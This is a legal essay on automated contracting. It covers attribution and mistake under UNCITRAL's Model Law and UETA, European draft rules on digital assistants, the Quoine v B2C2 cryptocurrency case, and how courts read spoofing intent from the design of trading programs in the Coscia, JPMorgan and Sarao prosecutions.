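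According to paragraph 66 of the guide, a court should look for the person with the strongest link to the action. It can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and the action itself, and who benefited. The contract's nature and purpose, trade custom, and the parties' past dealings may also matter. The court need not establish what the person was actually thinking or that they knew about the system's individual operations.

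These factors will usually identify the buyer easily. But they could conflict when a consumer starts a free shopping assistant that a technology company controls and a merchant pays for, and the guide does not rank them.

An unexpected result is not enough to defeat attribution under article 7. The user must look for protection in other rules, such as the law of mistake, or in article 8, which states can choose whether to enact. Article 8 prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

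UNCITRAL's drafters made article 8 optional because they generally thought that existing law could handle unexpected actions and that a special rule might interfere with it. The article also departs from their usual principle that contract law should be the same whatever medium people use, because it gives someone who orders through a program a defence that someone who orders by letter lacks. But the defence is narrow, since the user still bears the risk of messages it could not reasonably have anticipated unless the other side had reason to notice. During work on the 2005 Convention, some had supported relieving parties of that risk.

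Under article 10, a party cannot escape the consequences of breaking a rule merely because it used an automated system. Air Canada made this kind of excuse when it tried to distance itself from its chatbot. But article 10 applies only if the party has broken a rule. If the rule forbids only what someone does knowingly or intentionally, the other side still has to prove the knowledge or intention.

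### An order for 1,000 lamps

Suppose a hotel with 120 rooms wants 100 new bedside lamps. Its purchasing agent, a learning system, misreads a stock report and orders 1,000 at $20 each. The hotel expected to spend $2,000 but now faces a bill for $20,000.

Under UETA, the hotel starts out bound by the order. Section 9 treats the order as the hotel's act, and section 14 allows a contract to form even though nobody at the hotel saw the order. The protection for individuals who make mistakes does not apply, because the program made this mistake. It would not apply even if a manager had mistakenly typed 1,000 into the hotel's own agent, because it covers only mistakes made in dealing with the other party's agent.

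The hotel has a stronger position if it had agreed with the supplier that any order above 500 lamps requires a confirming call. The hotel can then avoid the order if it followed its own part of the procedure and the supplier skipped a call that would have revealed the error.

Without an agreement like that, the law of mistake applies. The comment to UETA refers to the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the contract-law counterpart of the agency Restatement. Under its rules, if only one party was mistaken about something basic to the deal, that party can escape the contract only if it did not bear the risk of the mistake. It must also show either that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A supplier that has sold this hotel about 100 lamps a year for five years has reason to suspect that an order for 1,000 is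 a mistake. But a wholesaler that has never dealt with the hotel and ships orders of that size every day has no such reason, so the hotel will probably have to take the lamps or pay damages.

The Model Law gives similar results. Article 5 answers the objection that no person reviewed the order, and article 7 attributes the order to the hotel however surprising it was. If the country has enacted article 8, the hotel must then show that it could not reasonably have expected such an order. It may fail to show this if the agent's maker warned that the program sometimes misreads stock reports and recommended a spending limit that the hotel never set. According to the guide, information about the system may be relevant, but it should carry less weight if the user could not readily understand it. If the hotel shows that it could not reasonably have expected the order, it will probably succeed against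 its regular supplier and fail against the wholesaler. In a country without article 8, it would have to rely on the national law of mistake.

Neither set of rules changes the order to 100 lamps. If the hotel succeeded, it would be free of the order for 1,000 and would have to place a new one for the number it wanted. Under the guide, article 8 can remove a single term from a contract, but removing the quantity from this one would leave the parties without an agreed number.

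So the result depends mainly on what the supplier knew or should have known. This is hard to determine if the supplier's program accepted the order and no employee saw it. Article 8 reduces the difficulty because its test also includes what a reasonable person in the supplier's position would have known. Where a rule requires actual knowledge, a judge must decide whose knowledge counts, as judges did in the Quoine dispute.

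### The rule on state of mind that the drafters left out

UNCITRAL's drafters recognised that contract law often requires more than an expression of will. It may also matter whether a party intended a particular action, knew the circumstances or acted in good faith. In 2023 they discussed a separate rule on a party's state of mind. Paragraph 70 of the guide records a suggestion that a person's state of mind about a system's actions could be inferred from the system's design, including how it was programmed, and from the circumstances in which it was put into operation.

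The drafters decided against including a rule because legal requirements about state of mind, and the situations in which they apply, vary widely. They preferred to let judges identify the relevant factors in each case.

The suggested rule would have extended the reasoning in UETA's comment from the intention to be bound to knowledge and purpose generally. It would have worked well for deterministic programs, whose rules somebody wrote. The design and circumstances of the hotel's purchasing agent might show only that the hotel wanted supplies, set no limit and ignored a warning. These facts could support a finding that the hotel was careless, but they would hardly show that it knew about the order for 1,000 lamps.

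The drafters were probably right to be cautious in a text meant for many different legal systems. But their caution means that a state enacting the Model Law gets a rule for attributing an order to a person, and no rule for determining what that person knew.

The UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a resolution adopted without a vote, recommends that all states consider the model law favourably. A model law has no force until a legislature passes it, and it is unclear whether any state has enacted this one. Such texts can spread widely over time, and more than 90 states have enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 *Model Law on Electronic Commerce*. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, a new Commonwealth template is meant to help member states adopt the later texts, including the one on automated contracting.

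### European drafts for businesses and consumers

Businesses don't have to wait for legislation if they can agree on the rules themselves. The European Law Institute, an independent association of lawyers, is preparing standard terms for that purpose with UNCITRAL. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, expect legislation to take time because legislators have other priorities. The Institute has not yet approved their working draft of the terms, dated 28 May 2026. The project is due to run until March 2027, according to the Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*.

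Like the Model Law, the draft starts from the position that the party using a system bears the legal effects of what it does. The parties then choose how to treat an "unexpected outcome", for which the draft offers three definitions: an action outside the limits set in the contract, an action the parties could not reasonably have expected, or an action that departs from the limits or objectives the user set in the system. If the hotel's contract capped orders at 500 lamps, the order for 1,000 would be unexpected under the first definition. If the contract had no cap but allowed the hotel to set one in its own agent, and the hotel set it at 150, the order would be unexpected under the third.

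The consequences depend on a further choice:

- Under option A, an unexpected outcome does not bind the user.
- Under option B, the user must object promptly, and the two parties may then decide together to release it.
- Under option C, the user is not bound but must give prompt notice, and it can also choose to accept the action.
- Option D also requires prompt notice, and a user who fails to give it remains bound.

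Several of these choices would favor the hotel much more than article 8 does. Under option A, it could reject the order for 1,000 lamps even if the supplier had no reason to suspect a mistake, so the supplier would bear the cost of the hotel's faulty software. Option B protects the supplier far better, because the hotel seems to need the supplier's consent. Options C and D would let the hotel take some advantage of price changes. If the market price of the lamps rose from $20 to $25 just after the order, the hotel could keep all 1,000 and be $5,000 better off, and if the price fell, it could reject them. The prompt notice requirement limits this advantage but doesn't remove it.

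Under the draft, each party also warrants that its system's settings match the contract. If the parties have agreed on which systems they may use, they can also provide that a party using any other system bears the effects of that system's actions and cannot argue that they were unexpected.

The European Law Institute had already written separate rules for consumers, who have less bargaining power. Its members adopted 25 articles on "digital assistants" for consumer contracts in April 2025, according to its *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The articles are non-binding proposals for legislators. Article 6 keeps consumers in control by requiring suppliers of assistants to let them confirm or object, or opt out entirely. Article 22 limits the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations.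 Under article 7 of the Model Law, by contrast, a surprising action is still attributed to the user.

The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) reports criticism of the rules. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned whether the rules treat assistants as tools, given how much they resemble agency law, and whether they are fair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, warned that some of the obligations might be too rigid and discourage innovation. Tang's concern about traders is strong, because a shop that receives an ordinary-looking order cannot tell that a customer's assistant has malfunctioned, and the consumer or the assistant's supplier is usually better placed to prevent the malfunction.

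The European Commission has since proposed binding rules that try to establish the consumer's wishes in advance. Its Digital Fairness Act, presented on 11 November 2026, would apply to traders that offer consumers software able to conclude contracts. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the central provision, article 26, would require consumers to choose on first use whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria they set, such as a price above a certain amount, or none. They could change their choice at any time. A record of that choice would be better evidence of what they meant to authorise than anything a court could infer from the design of a learning system.

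Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, even a consumer who had chosen full automation would have to confirm a purchase if the software's provider was paid for proposing it or had a conflict of interest involving the merchant. The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council had not yet taken positions on it when the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) appeared, the day after the proposal was published.

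## Mistake: whose knowledge counts when two programs trade

The hotel's order for 1,000 lamps left open whose knowledge counts when a program accepts a mistaken order and no employee sees it. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute about cryptocurrency trades between programs. As far as the judges knew, no court had faced it before.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

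Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where customers traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. Quoine was also the exchange's main market-maker, a trader that constantly offers both to buy and to sell so that others can always find someone to trade with. One of its programs read prices from other exchanges and made these offers automatically.

On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed several passwords and forgot to update this program. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders for ether against bitcoin. Nobody noticed, because its error alerts were off. Over the next six days the existing orders ran out.

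Late on 19 April, Quoine's platform calculated from the few remaining orders that two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, no longer had enough collateral for the ether they had borrowed. It automatically started buying ether for them at the best price on offer to repay the loans. Pulsar's first purchases cost about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, the normal rate. As the cheaper offers ran out, the price climbed to 1 bitcoin, and at 11.52 pm the platform reached offers at about 10 bitcoin from B2C2, an English trading firm.

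In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, though the ether was worth only about 12 bitcoin at the normal rate. Pulsar's account held only 13.5 bitcoin, but the platform did not check whether customers could pay, and it debited more than 3,000. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and took the bitcoin back. Quoine's terms made filled orders irreversible, so B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

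Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written almost all of its trading program. The program calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on an exchange. If there were too few orders, the calculation would fail and the program would stop. To prevent this, Boonen had the program always include a fallback price, which he had set in June 2016 at 10 bitcoin for sales of ether. The program was deterministic, and on 19 April it operated as he had written it.

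### Why the other side's knowledge matters

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, a mistake by only one party to a contract. As in *Lucy v. Zehmer*, one side's private thoughts matter only if the other side knew of them, because a person who knows an offer is a mistake has not relied on it in good faith. In an earlier Singapore case, online shoppers who ordered hundreds of printers at an absurdly low price could not enforce the sales because they knew the price was wrong.

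Singapore has two versions of the rule. Under the common law version, the mistake must concern a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other side must have actually known of the mistake or deliberately ignored the obvious. The contract is then void, meaning that it never existed. The second version comes from equity, more flexible rules that judges developed to soften the common law. It requires only that the other side should have known of the mistake, but that side must also have acted unconscionably, for instance by deliberately keeping quiet about a suspicion. The contract is then voidable, so a court can cancel it and can protect outsiders when it does.

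A mistake about a contract's terms is different from a mistaken assumption behind the deal. In *Smith v Hughes*, an English case from 1871, a racehorse trainer bought new oats thinking they were old. He could escape the contract only if the seller knew that he believed the seller was promising old oats. It was not enough for the seller to know that he thought the oats were old.

Four of the five judges in the Singapore appeal held that Pulsar and Tomita had made no mistake about a term. The platform had placed exactly the orders it was programmed to place, at the best available price, and the customers' mistake was to assume the platform would work properly. This was probably enough to defeat the common law defence. But the majority left open whether equity might cover mistaken assumptions too, so it also considered what B2C2 knew. The ruling on knowledge is therefore somewhat less authoritative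 than if the whole case had depended on it.

### The programmer's state of mind

The doctrine of mistake depends on what a party knew before the contract was made. The Singapore Law Review's *Algorithmic contracts* explains that the parties here could only have learned of the mistake afterwards. Two law academics, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, pointed out that if the rule were read literally, the doctrine would not apply to anyone who trades by program.

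In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), Quoine argued that the Singapore International Commercial Court should imagine the traders meeting on the floor of an exchange just before the trades, and ask what they would have known. It also argued, citing Chopra and White, that the programs were their users' legal agents. The trial judge rejected the imaginary meeting as artificial and declined to decide whether programs could be agents. He compared B2C2's program to a kitchen blender, which has no mind of its own. With a blender, the relevant knowledge is that of the cook who fills it and switches it on. But a trading program acts long after it is set up, so the judge looked to what the programmer who made it work as it did knew when he wrote the relevant part.

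The Court of Appeal agreed that the programmer mattered but extended the period. Its rule has three steps:

1. The court identifies the programmer, because a deterministic program does only what its programmer set it to do.
2. It examines what the programmer knew from the time of writing until the contract was formed. It also counts what anyone running the program learned in that period, so a trader cannot discover a mistake, leave the program running to profit from it, and then plead ignorance.
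3. It asks whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would ever accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of such a mistake.

Low and Mik had objected that no programmer can know about a future mistake. The majority replied that he need only have the type of mistake in mind. Suppose someone writes a program that looks for misplaced decimal points in other traders' orders and accepts those orders at once. He satisfies the third step even though he cannot know who will make the error or when.

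The majority was not entirely consistent about how much the programmer must foresee. In one passage, he must foresee that the offer "would only ever be accepted" by someone mistaken. In another, it is enough that he contemplated, or should have contemplated, that a mistake might arise and designed the program to exploit it. A trader who sets an extreme price hoping to profit from both other people's errors and genuine market shocks would fall outside the stricter wording but probably within the looser one.

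The majority said that a contract formed when one program accepted the other's offer, and it looked to an earlier time only when assessing knowledge. Clifford Chance's *Legal considerations around smart contracts* (2021) misreads the court as holding that the contracts were made when the programs were set in motion, which it calls "apparently nonsensical".

### What the court made of Boonen's program

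Quoine argued from the program's design that Boonen meant to exploit other people's errors. Its expert noticed that the fallback price for selling ether reached the market, while the equally extreme price for buying it did not, because the program discarded orders worth less than $20. The program limited the amount of ether it could sell but not the amount of bitcoin it could receive. Boonen had also lowered the fallback price from about 50 bitcoin to 10, which made the exchange less likely to reject it, and had changed some settings on 13 April, the day of Quoine's password error.

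The trial judge accepted an innocent explanation for each of these facts. Ether was a new currency in 2016 and Boonen considered it the greater risk, so he limited how much of it the program could trade. The price of 50 had come from one setting shared by all currency pairs, which he replaced with a separate setting for each pair when he tidied up the code. The changes on 13 April were routine adjustments to B2C2's target holdings.

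Boonen admitted that he chose prices at which B2C2 "would not regret" a sale, and that he hoped to profit if one occurred. But he thought a sale unlikely and had never considered how the exchange treated customers who borrowed. The judge found the programming opportunistic but not sinister, and said that this was the most troubling part of the case.

The appeal judges saw no reason to overturn these findings. They said Boonen could have known of the customers' mistake only if he had foreseen a "perfect storm" that began with the fault in Quoine's program. There was also no evidence that he learned of the fault before the trades. Quoine therefore lost on the contract claim. B2C2 was limited to damages because the price of bitcoin had risen so much by the trial that the judge thought it too harsh to make Quoine hand over the coins.

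### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He agreed that there had been no mistake about a term, so he relied on equity. He tested for mistake by considering what any reasonable trader would have thought of the trades, knowing the circumstances in which they happened. He considered it obvious that such a trader would have thought something had gone badly wrong, since nobody would otherwise sell bitcoin at a 250th of its value.

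Mance's best evidence was an email that Boonen sent to Quoine at 6.15 the next morning, with a subject line that began "Major Quoine database breakdown". The trial judgment had not mentioned it. The majority thought the email came too late to show what Boonen knew before the contracts were made, and that it suggested he was surprised, which counted against his having set a trap. Mance thought it showed what B2C2 would have known at once if anyone there had been awake.

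Mance argued that the majority's test was almost impossible to satisfy. It required the programmer either to have foreseen the particular error, which nobody can do, or to have believed that no trade at that price could ever be genuine. A programmer who could imagine one extraordinary market event that might justify the price would not meet the second condition. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

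The majority answered that the traders had chosen a system that gave nobody a final chance to review the terms, and that they could have bargained for one. The facts give this argument some force. Other exchanges had clauses that let them reverse abnormal trades, and Quoine had been considering one, which it adopted five months after the incident. The trial judge also listed six further errors or omissions without which Quoine would probably have avoided liability, including the missing check on customers' balances. Mance replied that the law of mistake has always helped people who could have written a better contract, and that the same thing could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

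On these facts Mance's result seems fairer. B2C2 would have lost only a windfall, and it knew within hours that something had gone wrong. His test is harder to apply when the price is less extreme. A price 30 per cent away from the market could come from a fault or a real panic, and traders need to know quickly which deals will stand. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's program had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Mance's answer was that equity can refuse to cancel a sale when cancelling it would harm an innocent buyer, but the outcome would then depend on how fast the winning program resold.

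Mance's approach resembles article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, and an objective test also has support in the law on interpreting contracts. In *Smart legal contracts* (2021), the Law Commission of England and Wales advised courts to interpret a term written in code as a "reasonable coder" would. That test would not have helped Quoine, because any coder would have read B2C2's fallback price as 10 bitcoin.

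Dhanoa (2021), in *Making Mistakes with Machines*, argues that the Singapore courts reached the right result but were wrong to consider only the programmer's knowledge and intentions. This criticism fits the trial judgment better than the appeal judgment, which also considers the knowledge of whoever runs the program. Dhanoa suggests asking first whether the party trying to escape the contract had assumed the risk of the mistake, as the American *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* does. This approach might have settled the case without two days of cross-examination about Boonen's motives, since filled orders were final under the exchange's terms. If neither side had assumed the risk, though, a court would still have to decide whose knowledge counted.

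### Learning systems, teams and bought programs

The majority's reason for looking to the programmer does not hold for a learning system. Suppose B2C2 had used one, trained on years of market data and rewarded for profit. It might have learned to ask 10 bitcoin for ether whenever other offers ran low, because the training data included occasional sales at extreme prices. Its developers could truthfully say they had never thought about that price or who would accept it. B2C2 would then win more easily than it did, although the system might earn much of its profit from other people's errors. Programs that need the least supervision would thus regain the immunity that worried Low and Mik.

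The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own", and confined his ruling to deterministic programs. A court could extend the rule by asking what the developers knew about the system's training instead of what they knew about the price. If tests showed that the system made its money when exchanges malfunctioned, and the developers released it anyway, they arguably knew enough. The longer time frame would also cover a trader who saw this pattern in the results and left the system running to benefit from it. If nobody looked, a court applying the majority's rule would find no knowledge, or at most a failure to notice that falls short of unconscionable conduct. Mance's test would work as before, because it doesn't depend on what any programmer thought.

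A program written by a team raises a different problem. Boonen was unusual as a witness because he had written nearly the whole program and could explain why he chose each number. In a larger firm, one engineer might add a fallback price to prevent crashes, while a colleague in risk management knows that such prices are accepted only when an exchange has failed. The Court of Appeal did not say whether to combine what they knew. Under the American decision on the Bank of New England, a court could add up their knowledge but could not construct a purpose from it, and the majority's third step requires a purpose as well as knowledge. So the mistaken party would probably have to find one person who understood what the price would do and wanted it to happen, and that person may have left the firm years ago. Nik Yeo and Joseph Farmer, who commented on the trial judgment, suggested that a programmer's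 state of mind could continue to count until someone changed the code in a way inconsistent with it.

The rule is least convincing when a trader buys the program from a vendor. If the vendor's programmer secretly designed it to exploit errors, a literal reading would attribute the programmer's knowledge to the trader. Agency law normally would not, because the programmer does not work for the trader. If the programmer was innocent but the trader realised what the fallback price was for, the trader's knowledge would not count under the trial judge's version, which excluded the person who turns the program on. It would count under the appeal court's version if he kept the program running to profit.

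Pulsar and Tomita were much like a trader with a bought program, because Quoine's software placed their orders. Yet when the trial judge asked whether they were mistaken, he examined the beliefs of Pulsar's co-founder and not those of Quoine's programmers, which Mance found odd. The courts looked to the user's mind to decide whether there was a mistake, but to the programmer's to decide whether the other side knew of it. It would be more consistent to start with the user on both sides, and to count a programmer's knowledge only when the programmer works for the user. Boonen was both B2C2's director and its programmer, so the court did not have to choose between the user's knowledge and the programmer's.

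## Spoofing: how courts read intent from the design of a trading program

The Singapore judges looked in Maxime Boonen's program for a plan to profit from other people's mistakes, but accepted innocent explanations for its odd features. In Chicago in 2015, jurors heard about the features of two other trading programs and convicted the man who had commissioned them. The main charge was spoofing, which means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone trades against it. Placing an order is an ordinary act that becomes a crime because of this intent, so when a program places the orders, its design can be the best evidence of intent.

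### How a false order moves a price

An exchange keeps an order book, which lists the prices at which traders are offering to buy or sell and the quantity at each price. Traders can see the quantities but not who placed the orders. If the book shows far more contracts for sale than buyers want, traders expect the price to fall, and many of them, or their programs, react at once.

The appeals court's opinion in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017) explains the technique with corn futures, which are contracts to buy or sell corn at an agreed price on a later date. Suppose corn is trading at $3.05 a bushel and a trader wants to buy at $3.00. He bids for five contracts at $3.00. He then offers to sell 50 contracts at $3.04, another 50 at $3.03 as buyers pull back, and so on down to $3.01, which adds 200 contracts for sale to the order book. Other traders conclude that supply exceeds demand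 and lower their prices, and one sells him five contracts at $3.00. He cancels the large orders within milliseconds.

He then does the same thing in reverse, with a small offer at $3.10 and large bids beneath it, and sells his five contracts for ten cents a bushel more than he paid. A standard corn contract covers 5,000 bushels, so he makes $2,500 before fees.

If somebody accepts one of the large orders first, he has to sell 50 contracts at a price he considers too low. He therefore needs to place orders close enough to the market price for others to notice and cancel them before anyone accepts them, which a program can do much better than a person.

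### Why the crime depends on the moment of placing the order

Congress outlawed spoofing in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". A companion provision makes a knowing violation a crime. As Judge Kenneth Ripple noted in the Coscia opinion, prosecutors don't have to show that the trader manipulated the market.

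Prosecutors have to show what a trader planned when he placed the order. Exchanges let traders cancel an order at any time until someone accepts it, and traders do so constantly. Coscia's lawyers said that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, cancel 98 per cent of their orders. A trader who offers 50 contracts and withdraws the offer a tenth of a second later has done nothing wrong if he was reacting to bad news, but he is guilty if he had decided to withdraw the offer before he made it, even though the exchange receives identical messages at identical times in both cases.

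The intent requirement also helped the statute survive a constitutional challenge. Coscia argued that the statute was too vague because nothing tangible distinguished his cancellations from other traders'. Ripple answered that the statute clearly covered Coscia's conduct, and that prosecutors can charge a trader only if they believe a jury will find that he intended to cancel the order when he placed it. On that reasoning, relaxing the requirement for software would bring back the vagueness problem.

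### Coscia's two programs

Michael Coscia, a futures trader, commissioned programs called Flash Trader and Quote Trader from the programmer Jeremiah Park. The trading that led to Coscia's prosecution began in August 2011 and lasted about ten weeks.

One round of copper trading shows how Coscia's programs worked. The program offered to sell five contracts slightly above the market, at 32755 in the exchange's units. It then placed large bids at 32740, 32745 and 32750, which made demand look strong, and someone bought the five contracts. Next it bid for five contracts at 32750 while offering 184 contracts in large orders at 32765 and 32770. The price fell, and the program bought five contracts back and cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second and gained Coscia one tick, the smallest price movement the exchange allowed, on each of the five contracts. The programs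 repeated the process tens of thousands of times, using more than 450,000 large orders, and Coscia made $1.4 million.

Park testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and that the large orders were "used to pump" the market. He had taken this to mean that Coscia wanted a reaction from other traders' algorithms. He had designed the large orders so that other traders would not fill them, meaning trade against them. The program cancelled them in any of three circumstances:

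- a set time had passed, usually measured in milliseconds;
- another trader had filled part of the large orders;
- other traders had completely filled the small order.

The exchanges' order records let the prosecution check the results against this design. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61 per cent of Coscia's small orders and 0.08 per cent of his large ones. On a second exchange, they filled about 52 per cent of the small orders and 0.5 per cent of the large ones. A compliance director there testified that traders normally place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. He said Coscia was the only person he had looked at in that period who had two sizes and two very different rates. The jury also heard about a study that found 0.57 per cent of Coscia's large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65 per cent of the large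 orders from other high-frequency traders.

Coscia's defence was that his orders were real, since other traders could accept them and did so thousands of times. In an earlier deposition, lawyers for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, had asked him why the program cancelled large orders, but not small ones, when they were at risk of being filled. "That's just how it was programmed", he replied. At trial he said the reason was obviously to reduce risk. The jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to 36 months in prison. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld the convictions and the sentence.

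### From the cancellation rules to a plan

Ripple did not set out the inference as a formal argument, but it seems to need these premises:

1. Coscia chose how the programs would behave. He commissioned them, he told Park what he wanted, and they worked as intended.
2. The cancellation rules made it very unlikely that a large order would trade in full. If nobody responded, the timer removed it. If someone began to fill it, the program withdrew the rest. If the small order succeeded, the program withdrew the large one anyway.
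3. The small orders had no similar protection, so general caution cannot explain the rules.
4. The large orders were useful to Coscia even if they never traded, because they moved the price towards his small orders.
5. A person who sets up an order to move the price and then disappear without trading intends to cancel it when he places it.

The argument also assumes, though the court did not discuss it, that Coscia's plan for his programs counts as an intent to cancel each order. The statute requires that intent at the time of each order, but Coscia did not personally decide to place each of 450,000 orders. The programs placed them, in far less time than he would have needed to think about any one of them. Ripple wrote that Coscia had a "present intent to always cancel", which in effect treats his standing plan as accompanying every order the programs sent. The drafters of the Uniform Electronic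 Transactions Act had reasoned the same way when they traced the intention behind a contract to the programming of the machine. The assumption is sound here because the plan covered every large order alike and Coscia kept using the programs. It would be much weaker if he had left an old program running and forgotten about it, or if someone else had changed its settings.

According to the opinion, the cancellation rules, read together, "clearly indicate an intent to cancel", and the trading record was further evidence of that intent. This strongly endorses reading intent from a program. But the jurors also had Park's account of the decoy, and an appeals court reviewing a conviction asks only whether a rational jury could have reached it. The case therefore shows that a program's design can be a major part of the proof, but it leaves open whether the design alone would be enough.

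The evidence against Coscia was stronger than the evidence against Boonen. Coscia had explained his purpose to another person, who repeated it in court, and he was late in giving a reason for protecting only the large orders. His programs also repeated the same cycle for weeks, whereas B2C2's extreme price produced trades on only one night.

### Lawful orders that traders often cancel

Coscia compared his large orders with lawful ones that traders also expect to cancel. A fill-or-kill order must trade in full immediately or the exchange cancels it. A stop-loss order sells only if the price reaches a certain level, so it may never trade. Ripple answered that traders design these orders to execute when certain events occur, and cancel them only if some later condition is met, while a spoofer never intends the large order to trade.

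This distinction is right in substance, but its wording is slightly off, because Coscia's program also cancelled orders in response to later events. One can describe almost any order as a plan to trade, or as a plan to cancel, unless something else happens first. A clearer test is which outcome the trader would regard as a failure. Someone who places a fill-or-kill order wants to trade and has failed if the exchange cancels it, whereas a spoofer has failed if the order trades, because it was a decoy that he planned to cancel.

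Coscia's three cancellation rules differ in strength as evidence under this test. A time limit is weak evidence, since an honest program may also withdraw prices that are a few milliseconds out of date. Cancelling one order because another has traded can also be innocent, for instance if a trader would accept either of two deals but can afford only one. The rule about partial fills is much stronger evidence, because it withdrew an order just as the order began to fill, which is the result an honest trader would want.

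Even that rule could have an honest purpose. The first fill may be a warning that the other side knows something, and a careful trader might want to stop there. But a trader with that worry could offer five contracts at a time instead of fifty. The partial-fill rule and the difference in size therefore support each other, and together they are the strongest part of the case. (In one passage the opinion describes the rule as applying when "a single large order was filled", which would be weaker evidence, since a whole large order could then trade.)

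A high cancellation rate does not by itself prove intent to spoof. Ripple distinguished a 2016 civil case in which a court rejected the theory that orders which traders later cancelled must never have been genuine. He also distinguished a 2009 prosecution of propane traders in Texas accused of bidding to mislead the market. The judge in that case found that the bids were not misleading because the defendants were willing and able to honour all of them. A program that places huge orders to move a price, and leaves them in place for anyone to accept, therefore probably falls outside the definition of spoofing.

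The Seventh Circuit returned to conditional plans to cancel in *United States of America v. Gregg Smith, Michael Nowak, and Christopher Jordan* (Kirsch, 2025). Smith and Nowak traded precious metals at JPMorgan and entered their orders by hand. They argued that spoofing requires an unconditional intent to cancel, and that the evidence showed at most a plan to cancel if their genuine order on the other side was filled. The jury had convicted both men even though the trial judge told jurors to look for an unconditional purpose.

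Judge Thomas Kirsch thought the word "unconditional" was unnecessary, because a person with a conditional intent to trade does not intend to cancel. The question is whether the trader placed the order to trade on it or to shift the market. Kirsch wrote that a spoofer naturally waits until his genuine order has traded before cancelling the false one, since "that's the whole point of spoofing".

The *Model Penal Code*'s rule on conditional purposes does not bind federal courts, but it offers another way to reach these results. Under the rule, a conditional purpose still counts as a purpose unless the condition removes the harm the law is meant to prevent. A plan to cancel a false order once the genuine order has traded would count as an intent to cancel, because by then the false order has already misled people. A plan to cancel a fill-or-kill order if nobody accepts it at once would not count,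 because such an order doesn't stay in the book to mislead anyone. This rule seems better than Kirsch's formula, under which a defendant could still try to present a plan to cancel as a conditional plan to trade.

The prosecutors in the JPMorgan case had no program to examine, so they needed other evidence of the plan. In a set of 100 trading episodes, other traders filled 0.18 per cent of the contracts in Gregg Smith's suspected spoof orders and 79.11 per cent of those in his genuine ones. Three former colleagues who admitted to spoofing testified against the two men. One recalled Smith complaining when other traders accepted his false orders, and another had seen him throw his glasses at his screen when it happened. Like Coscia's rule about partial fills, these reactions showed which outcome the trader regarded as a failure. The jury still deliberated for more than a week, and at one point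 announced that it was deadlocked.

Christopher Jordan, whom the government tried separately, admitted that he had spoofed but told an FBI agent that he did not think it was wrong. Kirsch held that Jordan's belief was irrelevant to the wire fraud charge, because the prosecution had to prove that he intended to deceive, not that he knew he was breaking the law.

The court also confirmed that spoofing is a form of fraud, because placing an order implies a willingness to trade that the spoofer does not have. The law firm Quinn Emanuel criticizes this reasoning as possibly too simple, because anyone who accepted a spoof order would have had a binding deal. That is correct in contract law, since under the objective test in *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a spoofer's hidden plan to cancel would not release him from a sale. But although the order is a genuine offer to anyone who accepts it, it misleads everyone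 else about supply or demand. Ripple had made a similar point when Coscia insisted that his orders were real, adopting the prosecution's phrase that Coscia confused "illusory orders with an illusion of market movement".

The CFTC's separate civil suit against Smith and Nowak ended in consent judgments on 22 December 2025, and Smith agreed to pay $200,000, according to FX News Group's *CFTC lawsuit against former JPMorgan traders comes to an end*. In September 2025, the CFTC had settled another spoofing case for the same amount, over trading in stock index futures in 2022 (Mondo Visione's *CFTC Sanctions Colorado Trader And Illinois Company To Pay $200,000 For Spoofing*, 2025).

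### When a programmer shares the trader's intent

The features of Coscia's programs showed his intent because he had asked for them and used them. The same features are harder to interpret as evidence against the programmer. Two prosecutions over Navinder Sarao's trading show the difference.

Sarao traded futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The CFTC (2015) alleged that one of his programs put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the price for more than two hours before the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016 (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*). He admitted placing thousands of orders he did not intend to trade, partly through an automated program, and making at least $12.8 million.

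Sarao had also put his intent in writing. An indictment from the U.S. Department of Justice (2015) quotes his February 2009 email to a programmer: "If I am short I want to spoof it". "It" was the market, and a trader who is short profits when the price falls. Because Sarao had told the programmer what the software was for, prosecutors did not need to infer its purpose from its features.

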